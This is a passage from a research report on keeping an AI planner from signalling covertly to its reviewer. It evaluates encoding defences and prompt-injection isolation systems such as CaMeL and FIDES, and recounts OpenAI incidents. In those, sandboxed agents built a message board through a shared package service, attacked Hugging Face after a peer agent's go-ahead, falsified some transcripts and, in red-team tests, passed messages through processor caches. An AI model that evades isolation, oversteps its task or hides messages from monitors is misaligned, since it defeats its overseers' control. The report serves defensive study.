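| Logging for a later audit | 0.315 | 62.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.241 | 59.7% |
| Cleaning up messages | 0.181 | 74.8% |
| Oversight by a gatekeeper | 0.000 | 68.8% |
| Schema only | 0.000 | 83.3% |

Paraphrasing removed less than a quarter of the advantage. It reduced the share of tasks done correctly only slightly, which fits the other evidence that rewriting leaves meaning intact. Logging did not change what a decoder could recover, though it might help investigators afterwards. The schema removed the most advantage and had the highest share of tasks done correctly.

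The type of task mattered as much as the defence. The average advantage was 0.345 for both planning and negotiation, 0.131 for tool use and 0.024 for summarisation. Tailor recommends stricter tie-break rules and schemas for tasks with many acceptable alternatives.

A schema alone usually leaves the planner many valid choices, which could still carry information. The zero for schemas means only that the decoders Tailor tried found nothing, and a reviewer that interpreted those choices as the planner did might do better. In a stricter set of tests on the full protocol, the highest decoder advantage was again 0.0000, but a separate estimate of the information revealed reached 0.0636 bits. That could be a real leak too faint for the decoders or an error from limited data. Because schemas alone already scored zero, this measure can't show any improvement from the rest of the protocol, so the case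 for the proofs rests on the theory.

Tailor is the only author, and the agents ran on small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. More capable models might signal better or follow a schema more reliably, so the averages are a poor guide to how those models would perform. The finding that paraphrasing ranks below schemas is more credible, because the theory predicts it.

With a proof for every message, a typical turn took 27.5 seconds, which is tolerable for planning a business trip but too slow for a conversation. Tailor also tested proving about one message in six. Messages without a proof then took a third of a millisecond, and the verifier still ran its remaining checks every time. But a planner that cheats rarely will probably escape spot checks. If a fraction *f* of the admitted messages is invalid and an auditor examines *m* of them at random, the chance of missing every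 invalid one is (1 − f)ᵐ. Fifty checks miss them all about 8% of the time if 5% of messages are invalid, and 95% of the time if one in a thousand is.

### A budget for the remaining bits

Metere's software limits the remaining capacity by giving each destination a budget of hidden bits. The budget refills at a fixed rate, and each message reduces it by the estimated number of hidden bits it could carry. When the budget runs out, the software delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Suppose the reviewer's budget holds 20 bits and refills at 2 bits an hour, and each plan can carry 7.3 bits, like the sorted plans with fixed tools and free priorities. Two plans can go through immediately, which leaves 5.4 bits, and a third has to wait 57 minutes.

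For plan review, the estimate should come from the schema. Metere's estimates depend mainly on how random a message looks, which helps catch encoded blocks of data but would count a choice between two hotels as almost nothing. A refilling budget limits the rate but allows bursts, so the budget for plans should be a fixed total for each trip.

Metere's results depend heavily on settings. With every text defence on, none of the hidden bits in the text tests got through. By default, several defences only raise an alert, and the average reduction was 60.2%. Metere chose this default so that a new installation doesn't disrupt legitimate messages. The tests used signalling methods that Metere had built, so the result with every defence on has the same limitation as Tailor's zero.

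Metere also concedes that no monitor can remove the last bit, because an agent can always signal by sending a message or staying silent. Desmedt's sender can do the same by making the protocol halt. Desmedt doesn't count this as subliminal, since the warden sees the halt and can hold the sender responsible. A planner can likewise signal by failing to produce a valid plan, and the company will notice if that happens often. But the signal won't reach the reviewer if the software calls a fresh copy of it only when a valid plan has arrived, and never mentions failed attempts.

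## What do existing agent architectures isolate, and from whom?

Canonical forms, bit budgets and fresh reviewers all guard against a planner that might misuse its freedom. Most researchers who have built isolation into agents were instead worried about outsiders who plant instructions in the data an agent reads. They trust the planner and put the barrier between it and the outside world. Many of their mechanisms would also work between a planner and its reviewer, but several of their guarantees would not hold there.

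### Keeping outside data away from the planner

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. A *quarantined* model reads emails, web pages and anything else an outsider could have written, but has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes values between them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the controller stores the summary as a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can then have the controller display the summary without reading it itself. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, Willison allowed the controller to pass the answer to the privileged model after checking that it is one of them.

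Hiding the text from the privileged model doesn't make the values extracted from it safe. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, and an instruction planted in the notes could make it return someone else's. The privileged model would then follow the right steps but send the document to the wrong person.

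Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which a special interpreter runs. The interpreter tags every value, and according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might allow emails to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any others. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that users who are asked too often may start approving everything.

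SPA, the plan-first system by Girrens and Wang, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Its plans use only six kinds of step, including tool calls, conditions and loops, so software can work out in advance what each step could depend on. The analysis covers decisions as well as data. If a plan sends a reminder only when an invoice is overdue, SPA treats the reminder as depending on the invoice, even if the reminder's text never mentions it. SPA stores results for later requests but shows later planners only a description of each one.

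### One request through FIDES

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, combines hidden variables with labels and typed answers. Every piece of data has a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter value of each part:

(trust₁, readers₁) ⊔ (trust₂, readers₂) = (lower of trust₁ and trust₂, readers₁ ∩ readers₂)

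If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and, if one requests a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar.

1. The planner calls the email tool. Outsiders can write emails, so FIDES puts their text in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.
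2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether any of the emails requests a meeting, and specifies a yes-or-no answer. Constrained decoding enforces this. FIDES labels the answer as untrusted and as a yes-or-no value, and stores it in another variable.
3. The planner inspects that variable. It has now seen untrusted data, but only one bit of it.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to put the date, time and participants into a fixed structure. FIDES stores this too, and the planner doesn't read it.
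5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the stored details. Before the call runs, ordinary code checks its labels against the policy.

The strictest policy would block the last step, because an email influenced the decision to create the event. FIDES lets designers write a looser policy that allows one bit of untrusted influence, because each answer's label includes its type. A yes-or-no value ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. The meeting details could still be false, since the quarantined model copied them from an email. To prevent that, the policy would have to require trusted details as well.

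### What the isolation costs

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks, such as making a payment or a reservation, along with attacks that plant instructions in the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, extended CaMeL to teams of agents. They measured attacks on MultiAgentDojo, their own version of the benchmark, and also measured task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for an agent without label checks or CaMeL:

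| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES with GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| SPA with GPT-5.4-nano | 0.4% → 0% | 53% → 29% |
| CaMeL for teams, average of five models | 12.9% → 0% | Down about 25 points |

The FIDES percentages are simple averages of AgentDojo's four settings. When Costa and colleagues added the label checks to an ordinary planner, it completed only 42% of tasks, so the hidden variables recovered some of the loss. FIDES recovered more with a better model, completing 68% of travel tasks with the reasoning model o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues ran these tests without constrained decoding, so the results give little evidence of how well typed answers work.

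SPA lost so many tasks because 53% of its runs ended when the checks found untrusted data going to a tool that required trusted input. Ordinary work often involves this, as when someone pays an invoice using a number that an outsider wrote.

How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends on what it enforces. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on policy checks halved CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests with no policies, so the loss of 25 points excludes any effect of policy checks. The two strongest models they tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost only about 14 points.

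GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks on MultiAgentDojo without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking this as general immunity, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model in a large earlier test.

Nearly all of these losses come from stopping the planner from reading or using outside data. A barrier between planner and reviewer needn't do either, so we can't use these figures to estimate the losses it would cause. Those losses would come from the reviewer making mistakes because it sees less, which these benchmarks don't measure.

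### Turning the labels round

SPA explicitly relies on an honest planner, and Girrens and Wang exclude misaligned models from the threats they consider. Any name or number that the planner writes directly into a plan gets the same label as the user's request, because the planner has seen only trusted input. If the planner is the less-trusted party, that label is wrong, because nothing the planner writes can be trusted, even though the user's request and the company's rules still are.

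Changing this one label affects the whole system. SPA works out the label of each step from the values x₁, …, xₙ that it uses and from *pc*, the label of the decision to take that step:

label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

The result is never more trusted than its least trusted part. An untrusted planner chose every step, so *pc* and every step of every plan are untrusted from the start. Any tool that requires trusted input would not run until someone deliberately raised the label, which the reviewer's approval does in plan review. Existing designs raise labels only as an exception, but here it would happen for every plan the system carries out.

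Approving a plan needn't weaken its confidentiality. Garby and colleagues created a small programming language for agents and gave a machine-checked proof that a program can mark data as trusted without weakening the guarantee about who may read it. An approved plan could therefore keep the label of every confidential file the planner had opened, and a later check could still stop the system from sending the plan to the wrong person.

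Typed fields carry over well because a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, whoever gives it. Fixed checks also carry over, because wording can't change the result of a program that compares two prices.

Confidentiality labels are also useful, though coarse. FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model has read, since nobody can tell which parts influenced it. This is the right assumption for a planner that might signal covertly, but if the planner reads widely, the label on its output will soon include almost every restriction.

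Hidden variables are less useful in the other direction, for hiding the planner's text from the reviewer. The planner could pass the itinerary email as a sealed value so that its wording couldn't sway the reviewer, but the reviewer would then be approving an email it hadn't read. It would be better for trusted software to write the email from the approved bookings.

In SPA, the planner stores a description of each result, explaining its purpose and meaning, and later planners read these descriptions as trusted text. This is reasonable if the planner is honest, but a less-trusted planner could use the descriptions to send messages to later copies of itself, and to the reviewer if the reviewer also reads them.

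### Guarantees that don't carry over

CaMeL's central guarantee is that outside data can't add steps to a plan. This doesn't help when the planner chooses the wrong steps. FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, meaning confidential data isn't copied to places where it isn't allowed. It doesn't cover what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues considered the stronger guarantee of noninterference too restrictive, since it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. An outside attacker may see only a few of the agent's calls, but a reviewer reads the whole sequence, so much of the opportunity for covert signalling in plan review lies in the choice and order of calls, which explicit secrecy doesn't protect.

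According to *PolicySniff* (2026), Debenedetti and colleagues analysed three kinds of indirect leak: requests to outside servers that happen only under certain conditions, errors that change what the agent does next, and timing. CaMeL has a strict mode that treats later actions as depending on earlier conditions, which deals with their examples of the first two. It blocks their timing example by giving its programs no access to the clock used there. Tallam and Miller therefore seem to be wrong that CaMeL omits side channels. However, Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracking still misses some indirect flows.

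Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program written in their own programming language, setting aside what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. An agent they built in the language resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks. But like Rushby's definition, the proof does not determine how much confidential information a plan should release to the reviewer.

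Protection against outside data can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and found that text one agent had handled as untrusted data could reach the next agent as part of its instructions. They proved that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if one of their tools returns untrusted data. Their solution sends instructions and data separately and hides the data from the receiving agent's planner. A reviewer has to read the plan, so it can use only the first part of this solution. The reviewer's instructions can come entirely from the designers, and the plan can arrive separately, in typed fields with little room for commands.

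### Designs that don't trust the model

In Agent libOS, Zhang assumes that an attacker may control anything the model writes, which is much closer to the assumption needed for plan review. The system therefore checks each action when the agent attempts it, rather than relying on a trusted plan. The agent must have permission to use the resource, the task must allow that kind of action, a fixed rule or a person must approve it, and it must fit the budget. An action must pass every check, so an agent without permission to book flights can't book one even if a person approves.

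Zhang promises less for Agent libOS than the other designers do for their systems. Zhang doesn't claim that it stops outside text from changing an agent's plan, or that it provides general noninterference. In the main test suite, none of the 119 actions that went through was unauthorised, compared with 20 of 64 when the only safeguard was a request for confirmation. The tests ran scripted plans, so they show that the checks work as designed, but not how a model determined to get around them would behave.

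Agent libOS also requires clearance for messages to outside recipients, but not for messages between its own agents. Those internal messages have to satisfy a rule about what the receiving agent may accept. A company using Agent libOS for plan review would have to require clearance for messages to the reviewer as well.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the model out of the trusted part of the system. Each approval covers one exact tool call, so a planner couldn't get approval for a hotel at €140 and then book another. When a check fails, APPA lists possible remedies for the agent, such as completing an earlier step or getting approval from a particular authority. In tests on two benchmarks, protected agents completed 64–91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The remedies help an honest planner, but a dishonest one could use them to learn how the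 checks work, as it could with other detailed feedback.

### Letting a model decide what gets out

Labels can show that the writer of a message had seen a secret, but not whether the message reveals it. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use a separate model to judge this. Their system, FlowSeal, is for assistants that hold someone's personal records and deal with other people on that person's behalf. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message, letting through those to approved recipients and blocking those to banned ones. For anyone else, it can call the separate model, which sees only the relevant protected records and the proposed message. The model answers only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could itself reveal something about the records.

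The checker never sees the conversation, so an outsider who misleads the assistant there cannot mislead the checker in the same way. FlowSeal kept leakage to 0–3.3% of the protected items across eight kinds of attack. Assistants using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

A similar checker could compare a plan with the confidential files the planner had read. It would probably catch a planner that copied or paraphrased a secret. However, Shim and colleagues assume an honest agent that outsiders may deceive, and their proof of confidentiality holds only if the checker makes no mistakes. The checker looks for content derived from the files, so it would miss a secret encoded in the choice between two equally good hotels. It also has to read the planner's text, which could contain instructions aimed at the checker, and their study does not cover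 prompt injection.

What a model's verdict can do matters as much as its accuracy. In FlowSeal, a model's verdict of SAFE releases a message that the labels alone would have blocked. In Agent libOS, an optional classifier can make the system withhold an automatic approval or ask a person to decide, but it can't grant a missing permission. The second arrangement is safer for plan review, because if a planner fooled a checker that could only object, the plan would still have to pass every other check.

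### What the reviewer needs to see

FlowSeal's checker needs only two inputs because it has a narrow task. A plan reviewer, however, has to decide whether the plan does what the user asked and follows the company's rules, so it needs the request in the user's own words, the rules, and the exact actions the system will carry out if the reviewer approves.

A reviewer also needs facts. The judges in *Pause and Reflect* (2026) see a question and a line of reasoning but no source material, because they assess whether the reasoning makes sense, not whether its facts are right. A reviewer that sees only a plan has the same limit. It can notice that the flight home leaves before the meeting, but not that the hotel actually costs €175.

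One solution is to let the reviewer investigate. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that gather evidence before deciding, for example by retrieving a document or inspecting a system's state. This would help a reviewer catch false prices, but a reviewer that browses the web will encounter the same planted instructions as the planner. And if the plan tells the reviewer where to look, the planner chooses the evidence. Having trusted software supply the facts avoids both problems.

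Source tags like those in CaMeL could replace some of the planner's explanations. A reviewer should be more suspicious of a bank account number from an email than of one from the company's list of suppliers. The interpreter assigns the tags, so the planner can't rewrite them, but it can influence them by choosing where to look. With four possible sources, a tag therefore lets the planner hide at most two more bits in each field, which is worth accepting for information the reviewer can rely on.

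### Should anyone read the planner's reasoning?

Withholding the planner's reasoning from the reviewer closes a large free-text channel between them, but it can also hide problems that don't show in the finished plan. Suppose the planner added a taxi after noting that the manager never questions taxi fares. The plan shows an ordinary taxi, and the only evidence of a bad motive is in the reasoning.

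A summary in a fixed structure is a possible compromise. *JustDiag!* (2026), a system for finding the causes of technical faults, gives its judges a diagnosis and a compressed, structured justification, and by default withholds the agents' full conversation. This is meant to make judgements easier to reproduce, not to block hidden messages. The paper also warns that a low score may show only that a system records its reasons poorly. Plan review adds a further problem, because an untrusted planner would be writing its own summary.

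I think it would be better to separate the two jobs. The reviewer judges the typed plan without seeing the reasoning, while a second model, a monitor, reads the reasoning and can only object. A plan goes ahead if the reviewer approves it and the monitor doesn't object, so persuasive reasoning can't get a plan through that the reviewer would have rejected.

Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves 10% of bad plans and the monitor fails to object to half of all bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, 5% of bad plans get through. If the monitor misses every plan that the reviewer misses, 10% get through, the same as without a monitor. Adding a monitor also causes more false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of good plans and the monitor wrongly objects to 3%, up to 5% of good plans will be delayed.

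Designers shouldn't train the planner to avoid the monitor's objections, because the planner could learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which would make the monitor less useful. The objections should also go to a person and not to the reviewer, because they would reveal something about the planner's reasoning.

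## If the plan is clean, what else can carry messages between isolated agents?

Sending the monitor's objections to a person keeps them from the reviewer only if the reviewer can't find them elsewhere, such as in a shared log. The same applies to anything a filter removes from a plan. If the planner and reviewer can both use a folder, they have a second channel that bypasses the filter, and it may carry far more than the plan. Five steps from the trip's schema could carry at most 22.9 bits, while a single folder name of 100 letters and digits can carry up to 100 × log₂ 36 ≈ 517 bits.

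In 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents communicated across boundaries meant to keep them apart. In the first, from May to July, agents did so unprompted through a shared software service. In the second, a set of tests published in October, OpenAI told agents to look for routes, and they found some in shared hardware.

### Notes in a package service

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that run an agent's commands. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of these agents were supposed to work alone, many without internet access. But the agents could install software from Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI hosted internally, and many of them used the same login.

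The message board started with agents that couldn't finish their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent on 8 May needed online files it couldn't reach, so it tried to get to the internet through Artifactory and left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that was missing a different file left a note asking others to upload that file, although its reasoning shows it didn't expect this to work. Other agents soon found such notes and began writing their own.

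| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking others for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes Artifactory, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the notes |
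| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board, writing in the names of directories instead of in files |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it stops the evaluation |

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 per agent, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations,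 so most never used this board.

These figures leave out May and June, as well as some smaller message boards. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The figures are good enough to show the scale, but not for precise comparisons.

### Why erasing the notes didn't work

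In early July, OpenAI responded to a break-in in which agents had gained administrator powers over Artifactory. It removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the routes it knew agents had used. The leaders handling the incident didn't realise that agents were also using the service as a message board, so they weren't trying to stop the messages.

Closing it would have been hard anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post to the new board with only the permissions they needed to install packages. They also point out that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Even before the agents deliberately communicated, they could notice one another's installations. In Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, a directory's name would be one more attribute that every agent could both change and read, and a designer who checked only file contents would have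 missed it.

The agents didn't need a secret code either, because they wrote mostly in ordinary language. A planner can signal only so much through its choice of hotel, because the recipient has to interpret that choice the same way. Two language models that can leave each other notes hardly have this problem. As the July board grew, the agents added conventions for addressing messages, sharing files and settling conflicts. Anyone at OpenAI who opened the board could have read much of it, so it was a covert channel only in that the designers hadn't intended it.

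The notes also changed what other agents did. One agent had paused because attacking an outside company went beyond its task. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI says its agents didn't consistently distrust goals from one another, though some recognised the activity as wrong and left. A strict schema would keep a go-ahead like this out of a plan, but it wouldn't protect a reviewer that also read a shared board.

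A reviewer might have less reason to cooperate than those agents did. They were peers with similar tasks who could benefit from one another's discoveries, and none of them was reviewing another's plan. A reviewer trained to reach correct verdicts gains nothing from helping a bad plan pass. The case is therefore strong evidence that agents will communicate through a shared service without being asked, but weak evidence about how a reviewer would respond.

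### OpenAI's explanation and the missed warnings

OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training for legitimate teamwork. It trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and in rare cases they carried the habit over to tasks where the tool wasn't available. Typically, one agent left a note as a memory aid or while testing a system, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. Training then reinforced this behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

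Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The July evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to take part in the discussion. OpenAI allowed some models far more reasoning than its products do because it wanted to measure their full abilities.

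This explanation is plausible, but it comes mostly from reading transcripts afterwards. Transcripts can show that the behaviour increased during training, but not that teamwork training caused it. If OpenAI is right, a company that trains its planner to cooperate with other agents may also be teaching it to look for ways to get messages to the reviewer.

The missed warnings had more to do with people than with detection. Staff saw the message board in late May, and responders in June correctly linked it to the evaluation, but the leaders in charge on 5 July didn't know about it. OpenAI had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but an unfamiliar incident would be harder to catch than one the developers have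 already studied.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these sandboxes. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they're expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

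Agents can share a place to write that doesn't belong to the company running them. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents calling themselves OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 different names. The attribution rests partly on the agents' own statements. Still, a planner and a reviewer that can both read and post on the web could exchange messages on any site that accepts comments.

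### Messages through shared hardware

After July, OpenAI moved its agents' code into micro virtual machines. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* explains that ordinary containers hide programs from one another but share the kernel, the core of the host computer's operating system, so a kernel flaw can expose everything on the machine. A micro virtual machine gives each sandbox its own kernel.

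In September a model used a gap in the network settings to contact an outside chatbot. According to *Agent是关不住的* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, staff stopped the model about two and a half hours after confirming the alert. On 20 September OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and other use of its strongest models with tools, and resumed them on 1 October.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes tests in which the company's strongest models attacked its new defences. Agents in separate virtual machines, with no network connection or shared file, exchanged information. One route was the cache of the processor that the machines shared, where one agent could affect how quickly the other's data loaded. Other routes used a shared storage device and a cache of the certificates that identify websites. The processor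 and storage routes are timing channels of the kind that worried Lipner in 1975.

These agents found ways around the containment "when asked", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. OpenAI also gave them source code, configuration details and information about known flaws, and the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. The results therefore show that capable agents can build such channels under favourable conditions, but not that an agent would do so unprompted or with an ordinary planner's resources.

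The two agents in a hardware test were also both trying to communicate. They had agreed on what the differences in speed meant, and each could run code to create or measure them. A plan reviewer that only reads text and returns a verdict doesn't need to do either. OpenAI's sandboxes run an agent's commands, not the model itself, so this reviewer doesn't need a sandbox, and it has no clock to time the processor. Giving it tools to investigate a plan could also let it run code and measure those differences.

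虎嗅网 describes the channels as slow, which limits the theft of large files but matters less for a message as short as "approve this one".

OpenAI responded by patching software, tightening its networks, adjusting its monitoring and building an offline copy of the web for training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that the company's most advanced models will no longer have internet access while they train. Cutting off access removes meeting places such as the wiki, but it doesn't stop two programs on one processor from affecting each other's speed.

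### What a planner and reviewer share

Security Affairs' *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* recommends treating communication between agents as a security boundary. Agents that should work independently need separate stored data, login details and task information, and any channel between them should be one that the designers control. Together with OpenAI's changes and the older research on hardware, this gives a countermeasure for most of what a planner and reviewer are likely to share:

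| Shared resource | How a message could pass | Published countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Files and software services | One agent leaves something that the other can read | Separate storage, and services that are isolated, restricted or replaced (OpenAI) |
| Login details | One account gives both agents access to the same places | Separate credentials for each agent (Security Affairs) |
| Logs | The reviewer reads an entry that the planner influenced | Central logs that agents can't alter (Security Affairs) |
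| Memory stores | A note saved during planning turns up during review | Separate stored data and task information (Security Affairs) |
| Processor caches | One program changes how fast another runs | Time protection, which divides large caches and clears small ones |
| Host computer | Both agents depend on the same kernel | A micro virtual machine for each agent (The Stack) |

The countermeasure for logs protects the evidence but doesn't close the channel. That protection is important because Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. But a log that nobody can alter may still record text the planner wrote, such as a search for hotels. If the reviewer reads that log, the text bypasses the filter. The planner's log should therefore go to auditors and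 monitors but not to the reviewer.

A rule against editing old entries in a memory store doesn't stop a planner that can add new entries from leaving messages for the reviewer. A reviewer that starts each review afresh, with no memory store, avoids this problem.

Even with separate kernels and a divided cache, the planner and reviewer still share some hardware, including the connection to main memory. Running the planner's code and any code the reviewer uses on different computers would remove those routes too. This wastes some capacity, but a reviewer that only reads plans needs little computing power beyond the model itself. If the two models run on the same servers, the provider is responsible for keeping their work separate.

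Outside services are easier to overlook. Suppose the planner is allowed to hold a hotel room while it waits for approval, and the booking form has a box for special requests. A reviewer that looks up the reservation to check the price will also see whatever the planner typed in the box. The travel system could avoid this by having trusted software fetch only the price and dates for the reviewer. For every tool, designers need to check what the planner can change through it and whether the reviewer could see the result.

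A company could also test its own system as OpenAI did, by instructing copies of the planner and reviewer to try to exchange a harmless test message. OpenAI is working towards running such tests continuously, because a change that looks unrelated to security can open a new route. The tests should use the same tools, accounts and servers as the real system, since a cleaner environment might lack the folder or cache through which messages could pass.
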